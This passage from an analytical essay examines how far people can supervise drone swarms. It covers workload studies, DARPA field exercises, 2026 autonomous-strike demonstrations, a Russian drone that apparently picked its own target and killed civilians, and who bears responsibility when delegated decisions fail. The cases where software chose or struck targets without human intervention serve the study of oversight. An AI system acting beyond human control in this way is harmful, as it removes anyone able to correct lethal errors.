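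| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet, roughly | 198 | 382 | 482 |

With ten drones instead of five, the fleet's output nearly doubled, but the pilots' awareness of individual drones dropped by about a quarter. Judged by output alone, ten drones would have looked like a clear success. The researchers treat their fan-out estimate of 10.6 drones as an upper limit, but awareness had already dropped at ten.

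The smaller gain from the last five drones may reflect a shortage of work rather than overloaded pilots, since a fleet of 15 had only 532 points to inspect. On one measure of awareness, pilots improved as the fleet grew: they got better at saying which buildings had drones working on them. The researchers credit the display, but there were only five buildings, so pilots with 15 drones in the air could probably have scored well by guessing that all five had drones.

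Six pilots are too few for firm conclusions, and their scores varied widely with the largest fleet. All of them used the same display, so the study can't show that the three-dimensional model works better than a flat map. An early version of the display automatically zoomed in on a selected drone and followed it, but pilots complained that they lost track of everything else, so the final version moves the view more gently.

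In a real search, the number of drones would change. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* describes two online studies of such changes, with 34 people in all. Participants watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and they had to name its colour and rate their workload. The first study used between 4 and 20 drones and changed the number by two at a time. The second used between 8 and 24 and changed the number by up to 16.

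After a small increase in swarm size, people reported the same workload as usual or less, and after a small decrease, the same or more. These differences faded as the changes got larger. The researchers think a big change gives people a mental reset, and suggest that designers could deliberately use one to relieve the strain left over from supervising a larger swarm. Their accuracy results are a reason for caution, because people became worse at spotting which drone had vanished when the swarm grew by eight drones at once, and better when it shrank by eight.

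The paper reports these patterns without significance tests, and the researchers acknowledge that naming a colour after seven seconds is very different from supervising a search. They did not intend the task to model a real drone failure, but sudden changes do happen. If the flood search loses its relay, several drones may disappear from the supervisor's live map together, then return together with a backlog of detections. A display that brought them back one at a time might be easier to follow, but it would delay some of the markers.

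### Nobody varied who chose the positions

None of these experiments compared drones that chose their own positions with drones that did not. Williams and colleagues came closest, but in their experiment the supervisor set the spread of the ring, which followed a fixed path. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's drones changed course by themselves, but no group of participants watched the same events with drones that stayed on course. The study therefore can't separate the effect of a false detection from the effect of the movement that followed it.

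*FleetScape* hints at what to expect. With five drones, pilots rerouted them by hand to finish the smaller buildings first. With 15, they left most of the routing to the software, and one advised others to "just let it go". The pilots had the same authority over every drone in both cases, but they used it less with the larger fleet. As a result, the software chose more of the positions, though nobody had decided that it should.

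A direct test would keep the detector and the flooded streets the same and change only how the drones move. One group would supervise drones on fixed routes, another would choose each drone's next street, and a third would supervise drones that follow an importance map that detections can alter. Every group would get one convincing false detection near the edge of the area. At the end, the supervisors would colour in the streets they considered searched, and the researchers would compare their maps with what the cameras had covered. If the third group coloured in more streets that the cameras had not properly covered, self-positioning would have made them less aware of which streets had been searched, without their realising it.

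## What has been observed outside the laboratory

Field evidence can expose problems that simulations leave out, such as drained batteries, failed radios and gusts that bring drones down, though events in the field are much harder to measure. The most detailed measurements of one person commanding a large swarm date from November 2021. Accounts of the 2026 demonstrations describe newer technology but come mostly from the companies that ran them. The evidence from Ukraine consists largely of wreckage and of statements from one side of the war.

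### A swarm in a mock town

DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme held six exercises in the mock towns where the US military trains for urban operations. Two teams brought swarms to the last exercise, at Fort Campbell. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how one team's small drones and ground robots searched the buildings for information, used it to locate a target and then tried to secure the target. One person, the swarm commander, directed them from a room with no view of the streets.

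The team wrote a mission plan beforehand, and the commander started each phase with a signal. During the mission, the commander could also call plays, such as surveying a particular building. Each play went to a central program, the dispatcher, which translated it into instructions for individual vehicles. If the commander named no vehicles, the dispatcher picked nearby ones with suitable equipment. Each vehicle then planned its own route, and drones that ran low on battery could swap places with others. The commander could also adjust a play slightly, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*.

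The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table, and used hand controllers to turn, shrink or enlarge it. Vehicles on the same play had the same colour, and the commander could handle them as one group. Pointing at a vehicle brought up its battery level, radio status, current job and planned route. Sounds signalled important finds and lost vehicles, and a synthetic voice announced failed plays. The software displayed only the finds it classed as most relevant, unless the commander asked for all of them.

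The phrase "a single human" needs some qualification, because the swarm's commander had help from colleagues who changed batteries, ran the dispatcher and watched for danger on the ground. One of them told the commander which plans and plays to issue, so at least some decisions about what the swarm should do came from someone else.

On 16 November the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated ones, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. They were not all active at once, because drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and the mock enemy kept putting vehicles out of action. According to the university's account, up to 250 vehicles operated simultaneously, but the shifts that Adams and colleagues analyse closely involved fewer.

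### Half an hour of overload in seventeen hours

The commanders wore a microphone and a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. A separate meter recorded the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software estimated workload from these measurements, and the researchers counted any estimate of 60 or more as overload.

The paper reports 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377, or 3.1%, were in the overload range. That amounts to about half an hour in 17 hours. The paper gives the share as 3.2% because it divides 377 by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total. Nearly 2,000 of the estimates came from a rainy day when the commanders ran simulated vehicles from a hotel conference room, but leaving them out barely changes the result.

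Overload varied over time and between the commanders. On 16 November, 16% of the estimates showed overload during the first 35 minutes, when important visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. One commander was in overload in 4.8% of estimates and the other in 1.7%. Both had helped to develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the display for several hours a week, so a fire officer who had taken only a short course would probably find it harder.

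The estimates also lack a direct measure of visual workload, which is a large gap because commanding a swarm through a headset is mostly visual work. The headset had no eye tracker, and the researchers could not fit one under it. They instead used an average from a model of one person supervising one large drone, so the visual figure stayed the same however much the commander had to look at. During the visit, the overall estimates averaged about 55, with a standard deviation of 5. If they were all five points too low, about half of that period would have counted as overload instead of 16%.

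The software also erred in the other direction. Stress raises the heart rate, and the software seems to have mistaken some of this increase for physical effort. The true share of overload could be higher or lower than 3%, and 12,181 estimates from two people are not enough to determine which.

I would put more weight on what happened during the shifts than on the percentage.

### Low workload with the radio down

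On the last shift of the exercise, the two commanders shared the swarm. The researchers measured one of them, and all of that commander's workload estimates were in the normal range. At about 14:35 both commanders lost contact with their vehicles. At 14:40 the measured commander's estimated workload was 33.6, the lowest of the ten readings the paper lists for that shift. The commander had little to do because none of the vehicles could receive a command. An adaptive system of the kind Longo describes, which shifts tasks according to the operator's workload, might have classified the low reading as spare capacity.

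The longest period of overload, a little over four minutes, occurred on 17 November, when the team was running only 30 simulated vehicles. The radio network had been failing for much of the shift, and the system kept breaking down as the commander tried to issue plays. Workload evidently depended at least as much on faults as on the size of the swarm.

Later on that shift, the team launched real drones in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour. The commander started the plan at 13:31, but the display did not update. Drones of one older model began to fall out of the sky almost at once. The commander got position data back after about four minutes and, with colleagues already asking for a recall, started ordering that model home at 13:37. In Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' terms, the commander had the authority to recall the drones but lacked the ability for about four minutes.

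One commander also said the team once kept giving orders while position data was arriving at least half a minute late: "We were flying blind." A drone moving at 5 m/s travels 150 m in half a minute, so its symbol could have been several buildings away from its actual position.

The dispatcher caused a different problem when real and simulated drones were available together, because it assigned either kind to a play. At one point people were working among the real drones, so launching one by mistake could have injured them. The commander had to pick out simulated drones one by one and felt "red lined". Plays let one person direct a large swarm only while that person can trust the software to choose the vehicles, because without that trust the work again grows with every drone.

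The prepared plans had the opposite weakness. They took little effort to run, but the commander had no real way to change one during a mission, and "a single signal misstep can have very negative consequences". A workload gauge would have shown a very low reading even when one button press mattered most.

About every ten minutes, Adams and colleagues asked the commanders to rate their workload, stress and fatigue. Unlike the *FleetScape* researchers, who hid the display to test what participants knew, they did not test what the commanders knew about the swarm. The exercise is good evidence that two highly trained people could keep a large swarm busy, often without feeling overloaded, but much weaker evidence that they knew what the swarm was doing or could stop it in time.

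### Printed tags instead of people

The drones' recognition task was also unusually easy. DARPA marked the objects in the mock town with AprilTags, square printed patterns that a camera can read much as a phone reads a QR code. Each tag had a number, which the software looked up in a list to determine whether it stood for a civilian, an enemy, an explosive device or something else.

DARPA sensibly used tags so that the teams could concentrate on making their swarms larger. In the flood, this would be like giving everyone on a roof a large numbered sign, so that a detector would no longer have to tell the man in the brown coat apart from the tiles. The exercise therefore hardly tested the kind of onboard analysis that search drones need.

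Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with ordinary image recognition might produce more false identifications or have to display confidence levels, and that either could add to the commander's work. They say one can only guess how large the effect would be. As a rough indication, the 100 false alerts in the worked example of a flood search would take the supervisor nearly 17 minutes to dismiss, at ten seconds each.

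A supervisor would also need a way to check the detector's markers. In earlier OFFSET exercises, the team tried live video but found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost contact. Inside buildings, the vehicles had no contact at all. With tags, a commander could manage without pictures. But a supervisor who receives a marker for a possible person and cannot get a picture has only the detector's output to rely on.

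### The other team's 174 vehicles

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes the system that Northrop Grumman brought to the same programme. The system is also called RISE but is unrelated to the Swedish research institute. At the November 2021 exercise, one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The user gave commands with gestures that were the same on a laptop, a touchscreen and a headset.

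The two teams differed most in how their vehicles communicated. Vehicles on Adams's team, led by Raytheon BBN, sent everything through a central base station. Even adjacent drones could exchange positions only if both had a working link to the station, so the risk of a collision rose when a building blocked the signal. Northrop Grumman's vehicles formed a mesh, in which each could pass messages directly to its neighbours. The mesh seems better suited to a town, and the repeated network failures during the other team's shifts are consistent with this, although the comparison comes from the mesh's own developers.

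The figure of 174 is far above the usual fan-out estimates, but those estimates don't limit how many vehicles one play can direct. It is mainly evidence that the software and network could handle that many vehicles. A different test would be needed to measure how soon the user noticed that vehicle 112 had stopped.

### What people decided in the demonstrations of 2026

Companies choose which flights to announce, so a single successful demonstration is compatible with a wide range of reliability. A system that works on only 30% of its flights has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten flights, and one success is enough for a press release. Nothing suggests that the companies below selected a rare success in this way.

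Shield AI, an American company, makes Hivemind, software that flies aircraft without a remote pilot. Defence Blog's *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* describes a flight in which the company's V-BAT drone relayed signals between a ground station and several Hornet drones made by Destinus. People loaded the mission plans before launch and sent changes during the flight, and Hivemind adjusted the drones' paths.

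The V-BAT served as a relay, like drone 4 in the flood, but it may not have chosen its own position. Neither Defence Blog nor MilitaryLeak's *Shield AI-Destinus Campaign Achieves Milestone in Collaborative Drone Flight* (2026) reports that it did, and a relay that follows a route drawn by a person is not positioning itself. Defence Blog also praises drones that can reassign tasks in flight without human help, but this is the outlet's comment on the technology. The only changes it reports from Oklahoma are to flight paths and coordination.

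In a later test in Spain, which Shield AI (2026) announced in June, a Hornet flew the route and received new target information on the way. Although the announcement emphasises autonomy, the Hornet then carried out its final manoeuvre "on operator command", so a person kept the last decision.

A test in July came closer to a system in which detections determine where the drones go. L3Harris (2026), the defence company that ran the test with Shield AI, reports that uncrewed aircraft on a test range detected and analysed radio-frequency threats and responded "without human intervention". Hivemind steered the aircraft based on the analysis. If the analysis had been wrong, the aircraft would presumably have gone to the wrong place, as drone 2 did over the tarpaulin. Test ranges are a good place to measure how often that happens, because the people running the test know which threats are real.

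The Swedish test went further than any of these. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), describes the test, held on a snow-covered range in January 2026. Software from Scaleout Systems found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew a BAE Systems drone to it and dropped an explosive. A person had pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by with a working link throughout but never stepped in. Amir also reports that the drone relied on a map that people had drawn.

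It is hard to tell why the pilot never used the override. The pilot may have watched closely and agreed with every step, or may have had no good way to judge the ranking. Because the link was continuous, the test also did not show how a supervisor would cope after losing it, although the software did not need the link to choose. BAE Systems Bofors left the strike out of its press release about the event, so the public account depends heavily on the software's developer.

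In the same month, one operator at Camp Blanding in Florida commanded three armed drones that hit three separate targets, according to *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* (Prus, 2026), which is based on the company's announcement. US service members carried out the test. *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* (Inside Unmanned Systems, 2026) connects the test with the Defense Department's Swarm Forge programme and says Auterion called the test a "global first".

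The ratio of one operator to three drones would be the same whether the operator or the software identified the targets. An operator who identified all three targets and left the flying to software would have kept the decision that matters most in law and ethics, but one who approved three suggestions from the software would have had much less influence on that decision.

| Demonstration | What people set or decided | What the software did |
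|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, Shield AI and Destinus | Mission plans and changes in flight | Adjusted paths and coordinated the drones |
| Spain, Shield AI and Destinus | The mission, and when to start the final manoeuvre | Flew the route and the manoeuvre |
| L3Harris and Shield AI | The test on the range | Analysed signals and steered the aircraft in response |
| Sweden, Scaleout Systems | Mission, limits, map and start | Found, ranked and attacked a target |
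| Florida, Auterion | Command of all three drones | Helped to guide them |

The same trend appears in larger aircraft. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Hivemind flew Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to accompany fighter pilots, in formation for the first time and took them through air-combat manoeuvres. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports that the Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has also put several aircraft under one operator. Many companies advertise the number of aircraft per person, which suggests that customers ask for it. Buyers concerned about control would also ask how many flights failed and how quickly the operator noticed.

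### A wreck in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and several others believe Russia lets AI choose the final target. The source is Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report based on a New York Times article.

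Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the drone's wreckage contained a Jetson Orin (a small Nvidia computer) and unencrypted object-recognition software. Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, adds that investigators found no antenna and no link to an operator, and that the software had been trained to recognise propane tanks.

The Nvidia chip, which Kateryna Bondar of CSIS calls "the best proof" that Russia is testing autonomous targeting, shows on its own only that the drone could analyse pictures on board. Xu used a computer from the same family to send harmless event reports. The readable software is better evidence because it indicates what the drone was looking for. The missing antenna is the most important finding for human control because, unless the crash destroyed an antenna, nobody could have called the drone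 back.

People sent the drone to that petrol station and trained its software to look for tanks. Once it arrived, the drone apparently chose which object to attack. That is a narrower choice than picking any target in a city, but the people who launched the drone could no longer respond if civilians were sheltering nearby.

It is less clear that the software's choice caused the deaths. According to Staples, the drone missed the tanks and hit a wall, which a human-piloted drone can also do. The wreckage may not show what was in the camera's view in the last seconds or whether the software recognised a tank. Although several outlets carried the story, their accounts come from the same Ukrainian investigators, who know the wreckage best but belong to one side of the war.

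Staples describes the attack as apparently the first documented case of its kind in the war, but there is an earlier claim. *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), citing New Scientist, reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's statement that fully autonomous drones killed two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut two years before, in a one-off test. The manufacturer was in a position to know but also had a product to promote, and the article qualifies the claim with "if true". By contrast, the investigators in Zaporizhzhia at least had a computer and its software to examine.

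Official figures on everyday use are harder to interpret. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* states that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold within a year. That could be a rise from ten to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. The success rate could also have fallen. If attempts rose twentyfold, it would have halved. The figure also can't be used to count autonomous decisions to attack, because guiding a drone to a moving vehicle is a different task from deciding that the vehicle is a target.

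Software that guides drones in their final approach is in use in Ukraine, and at least one drone with no apparent link to an operator probably selected an object to attack. It is not known how often this happens or how often such software picks the wrong object.

### Why weak links move decisions on board

The Fort Campbell team repeatedly lost its radio network even though no enemy was trying to jam it. In war, jamming makes a dependable link even less likely, which is a reason to use the smaller models that fit on board a drone. GovAI adds that larger general-purpose models are better at taking context into account but are too slow for many flying tasks and have not yet proved reliable in changing conditions.

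GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best won't fit on most drones for at least one to three years. This estimate concerns memory and computing power, and a drone that can carry such a model may still be unable to use it fast enough or well enough to be worth flying. GovAI expects armed forces to put their most sophisticated autonomy first on a few large, expensive aircraft and on remote computers, while cheap drones use simpler systems.

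When a small drone loses its link, it loses both its human supervisor and the more capable model. In Venkat and Anjali's tests, the detector found fewer people without the second check on the ground. The drone would have to act on these poorer detections, and no person could correct it.

Links also fail more often in some places than in others. In the flood they fail behind the apartment blocks, and in war they fail where the enemy concentrates its jammers. A detector that does well on average over a whole mission could still do badly when it has to work without a link, so testers should report its results for those periods separately.

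GovAI also expects armed forces to field less robust systems where mistakes seem less serious, including for non-lethal jobs. Searching and relaying are non-lethal, but a scout drone's mistaken report can lead to a strike, and a search drone can fail to spot someone stranded on a roof. Whether a job is non-lethal is therefore a poor guide to how much checking the software needs. GovAI recommends that the Pentagon develop tests of whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making in harsh conditions, and that it keep training large numbers of drone pilots.

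In January 2026, 13 European teams gathered at a German military innovation centre to demonstrate drone flight without satellite navigation or human control, according to SPRIND's *WHEN DRONES DECIDE ON THEIR OWN* (2026). SPRIND, the German public agency that organised the event, had given each team up to €150,000. Such flights test whether a drone can navigate without help, but not whether it can detect when it should turn back and request human instructions.

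### Civil projects

Civil work has produced promising prototypes, but there is much less evidence about real emergencies. Shephard Media's *Shield AI successfully demonstrates autonomous teaming with V-BAT UAS* describes a demonstration, some time before 2024, in which three V-BAT drones detected, located and reported simulated wildfires. As in the flood search, several drones shared the work and sent reports. However, simulated fires are not obscured by smoke from a real fire and do not spread towards the crew.

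The Swedish innovation agency Vinnova funded a group of projects on drone swarms for accidents, natural disasters and industrial sites. Vinnova's *Autonomous drone swarms for a safer society* (2025) announced a demonstration day for May 2026. Vinnova's *Sweden Dynamics* describes one project that lets a single operator plan, control and monitor several drones while they search for, identify, prioritise and track objects. Vinnova's *Autonomous swarm monitoring and AI-based target tracking* describes another in which two drones share a monitoring task. Each project received 750,000 kronor and ran for about eight months.

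Any rescue service considering buying such a system should ask whether "prioritise" means ranking objects by how likely they are to be people or ranking people by how urgently they need help.

A finished project shows that a system can be built, but it is not evidence that a rescue service has relied on it. The footage on which a detector did so badly does come from a real emergency, the search for Patricia Wu-Murad. One case cannot establish how detectors perform in general, but this one is a good reason not to judge them by demonstrations.

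Rescue services have an advantage over the investigators in Zaporizhzhia because their drones usually come back. A drone that sends only small pictures over the radio can still store its full video on a memory card. After the flood, the fire service could look up when a drone had passed over each place where boat crews found people, and check whether the detector had marked them. This check would leave out anyone who was never found, so it would probably overstate how well the detector worked. Even so, it would give the service a figure for its own drones over its own streets in a real flood.

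## Who answers when a delegated decision goes wrong

Stored video can show where a detector failed and help investigators decide who should answer for a death. Three American military cases give some idea of how such investigations go. In each case, people approved the attack or could have stopped it, and the authorities are not known to have punished anyone.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an attacking F-14 fighter. The captain gave permission to fire, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

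Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, found from the tapes of the ship's Aegis combat system that the aircraft had been climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members had reported it as descending. Fogarty thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led them to distort the data without realising it.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses Aegis as its example of harm from a bias against automation. But the Vincennes crew seem to have misread their equipment more than they distrusted it. They believed a military identification code that had also come from a machine. According to Fogarty, an operator had probably left the identification equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner took off, so it picked up a real signal from a military aircraft on the ground.

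The Aegis display made it harder to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, because it gave the altitude as a number on a small screen and a person had to compare successive numbers. The Pentagon's review recommended showing altitude more clearly. The defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, rejected a recommended letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

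The case has little bearing on onboard filtering, because the correct data reached the ship's screens. For drone operators, it is mainly an argument for keeping raw readings, because a log of what the crew said to one another would have wrongly described a diving aircraft.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew, and an American F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot.

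A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, because the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed as well. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily compare the track with the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide and followed their rules of engagement. Their training had focused more on recognising threats than on false alarms.

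In the F/A-18 case, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the crew's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready without meaning to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. The system had engaged nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units, giving the software millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. This is the same base-rate problem as in the 20,000 tiles, but here a false alarm can launch a missile. The board recommended more operator involvement. The inquiries attributed the deaths to software, procedures, missing equipment and training, and no punishment of the crews became public.

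This case is the closest of the three to a drone that analyses its own data, because people acted on a machine's classification and had almost no independent way to check it. In their study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues blame the Army's organisation more than its individual operators, since the Navy ran a comparable system with quite different habits. A flood supervisor usually has minutes to decide, but that is an advantage over the Patriot crews only if she can use the time to get another picture.

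### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a bombing at Kabul airport, an American drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. People had followed his white Toyota on live video for about eight hours, believing he was preparing another attack. They mistook what were probably water containers for explosives.

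Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of law. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. The video showed a child at the compound about two minutes before the strike, though Said considered this easy to miss in real time. He recommended putting someone in the room whose job is to challenge the team's interpretation. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would not discipline anyone.

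No detector had filtered this footage, so the case can't show how people behave when one does. But it is some evidence that a supervisor with full video can still make serious errors. The team had a lead about a white Toyota, found one and kept the camera on it, and each new picture seemed to support what they already believed. Drone 2 did something similar with the tarpaulin. The Pentagon admitted the mistake only after journalists had examined security-camera footage from Ahmadi's workplace. That is some reason to want records that the organisation under investigation does not control.

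### Whether autonomy leaves nobody responsible

A responsibility gap exists when harm is done and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. In 2004, Andreas Matthias gave the standard argument that learning machines create such gaps. We hold people responsible for a machine when they know how it will behave and can influence it. A machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways its makers could not foresee and its operators cannot correct, so neither group has enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap.

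Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), considering who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target. The commander sent the weapon but did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong because fighting justly requires that somebody can answer for each death.

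These arguments apply poorly to most current drones. The flood detector, for example, does not learn during the search. Nobody can predict how the detector, map and other drones will interact, but that is closer to the ordinary unpredictability of a complicated machine.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the responsibility gap is four separate gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain to others, or to themselves, why they acted as they did. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from an institution. An active responsibility gap arises before any harm is done, when people don't know, or don't care, what they should do to prevent it.

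Distinguishing the four responsibility gaps is useful because one remedy rarely closes them all. Finding a culprit would give a bereaved family someone to blame, but might not explain to them what the software did. If the fire officer never learns that his detector misses people who are sitting still, he has an active responsibility gap even if nobody dies during the flood season.

The military cases also suggest that technology only partly explains the culpability gap. Nobody went to prison for the Kabul strike, although people made every important judgement. Institutions were already reluctant to punish honest mistakes, sometimes rightly, and autonomy makes that reluctance easier to defend.

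### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite problem is that people are too quick to blame the nearest operator. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, and one of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in a situation they had little practice with, because the automation had been reliable for years. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors.

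The British Post Office scandal is a worse example. According to Kahn and colleagues' automation-bias study, a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Post Office managers preferred to believe that hundreds of branch managers were thieves rather than that the software was faulty. The branch managers had to answer for figures that they had not produced and could not inspect. A drone supervisor would be in roughly the same position if someone died in a street that her map showed as empty.

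The same case can involve both a moral crumple zone and a responsibility gap. If the inquiry blames the supervisor, somebody has formally answered for the death, but she may not deserve the blame, and nobody has fixed the detector.

### Answering for a system that nobody can predict in detail

Critics of the gap argument reply that people can be responsible for deploying a system even if they can't foresee each of its actions. Suppose a detector finds 90% of people and 20 people need rescue. If the misses are independent, the chance that it finds all 20 is 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12%. The rescue service can therefore be 88% sure that the detector will miss at least one person, even though it can't know whom. An officer who deploys the detector with no plan for the people it misses can't call the first death unforeseeable.

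This is a good answer to Sparrow's argument about commanders, but it depends on someone having measured the 90%. An officer who didn't know about the detector's weakness has an excuse unless it was his job to find out, which it usually was. Treating ignorance as a complete defence would reward services for not testing.

Criminal responsibility is harder to assign. Commanders can be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but software can't commit a crime, so there may be no crime to prevent or punish. *Mind the Gap* (Human Rights Watch, 2015) makes this objection. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander personally acted with the required intent or knowledge, which is difficult after an accident.

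States can still pay compensation. A state is answerable when its armed forces violate the law of war, but an honest mistake may not be a violation, and the payment for Flight 655 was negotiated. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should have to compensate victims of autonomous weapons even when no person has committed a war crime. This would give states a financial reason to test the weapons, though it would not necessarily establish what went wrong.

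The case for holding makers responsible is strongest when they can foresee that supervision will lapse. Tesla told drivers to stay attentive while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, but the US road-safety regulator found that the design did not do enough to keep them engaged, and that foreseeable misuse had played an apparent part in at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023. Although drivers had a duty to watch the road, Tesla still had a duty to design for those who would stop watching. A developer who sells a fleet of 15 drones for one person to supervise should expect the same treatment.

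Makers can bear less of the responsibility when buyers forbid them to limit how a product is used. A government that insists on deciding for itself among all lawful uses takes on much of the responsibility for its bad decisions. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy that requires AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. It also reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons.

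The Pentagon's public position is that responsibility rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software, as a Defense Department official told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the presidential memorandum of June 2026 also keeps commanders at every level personally accountable. These statements don't specify how to divide blame between the operator, who is easier to identify but has only a few seconds to decide, and headquarters, which has several years.

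### Drone 1 leaves the bungalows

A failure in the flood search shows how the division might go. It involves no weapon and no obviously bad decision.

- **16:02.** The supervisor marks the street of bungalows as urgent. She also calls the play "search behind the blocks and keep the link", which lets the software choose the relays.
- **16:20.** Drone 1 has covered the western half of the street and marked nobody. The importance map stores one weight for each street, so the software lowers the weight of the whole street.
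- **16:24.** The link to drones 2 and 3 weakens. Drone 1 now has the least important job on the map, and the software sends it to join drone 4 as a second relay.
- **16:25.** A small label beside drone 1 changes from "search" to "relay".
- **16:40.** The supervisor sees no markers in the street and records it as searched.

The next morning a boat crew finds a woman dead from cold on a porch roof at the eastern end.

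The supervisor made the last decision, so an inquiry will probably start with her. She closed a street that no drone had finished. She had 15 minutes to notice the label, but she might have spent them directing a boat to a family on another roof. If her map left the eastern half of the street unshaded, and her training had covered plays that take drones away from urgent streets, she made an avoidable mistake. If the map shaded the whole street as covered, closing it was a natural response to the display.

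The person who let detections override the supervisor's priority without telling her is more responsible for the drone's departure than she is. She set the importance map at 16:02, and her setting was right. By 16:24, software had replaced her weight under a rule that somebody else had approved. She had no reason to think that her "urgent" setting would expire after the drone had covered half a street.

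The developer chose to store one weight per street, so the system treated a half-searched street as fully searched. That is a design fault, however accurate the detector was. The developer's position improves if the manual described the limitation and the fire service accepted it, although a warning deep in a long manual is a poor substitute for dividing the street in two.

Only the fire service could have prevented the death in several ways. It could have bought a spare relay, tested the play on a half-searched street, or barred anyone from closing a street until the flight tracks covered it. It also decided how much work to give one supervisor. Unless the records show that she ignored a clear warning, the service and the developer should carry most of the blame.

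Even then, the move may not have caused the death. If drone 1 had stayed, a detector that finds 90% of people would probably have found the woman. One that finds 45%, as YOLO11n did when Venkat and Anjali tested it in new places, would probably have missed her. In an English civil claim, the family would generally have to show that the error more likely than not caused the harm. The people responsible for moving the drone could therefore have a defence if the detector was bad, but the case against whoever bought it would be stronger.

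The claim could fail earlier, because English courts have held that a fire service generally owes individuals no duty to come to their rescue, although it can be liable for making matters worse. The family might then get an explanation only through an inquest or a public inquiry, and its accuracy would depend on the records the service had kept.

### The records that would decide the case

| Record | What it could settle |
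|---|---|
| Discarded detections, with scores and pictures | Whether drone 1 photographed the woman from a distance and the threshold removed her |
| Software version, detector, threshold and other settings | Whether the developer already knew of the fault, and whether investigators can reproduce it |
| Every change to the importance map, with its time and author | Whether a person or the software lowered the street's weight |
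| Link status, and the reason for each change of position | Whether the second relay was necessary |
| What was on the supervisor's screen | Whether the eastern half looked searched, and how visible the new label was |
| Her commands and radio traffic | What else she was doing between 16:25 and 16:40 |

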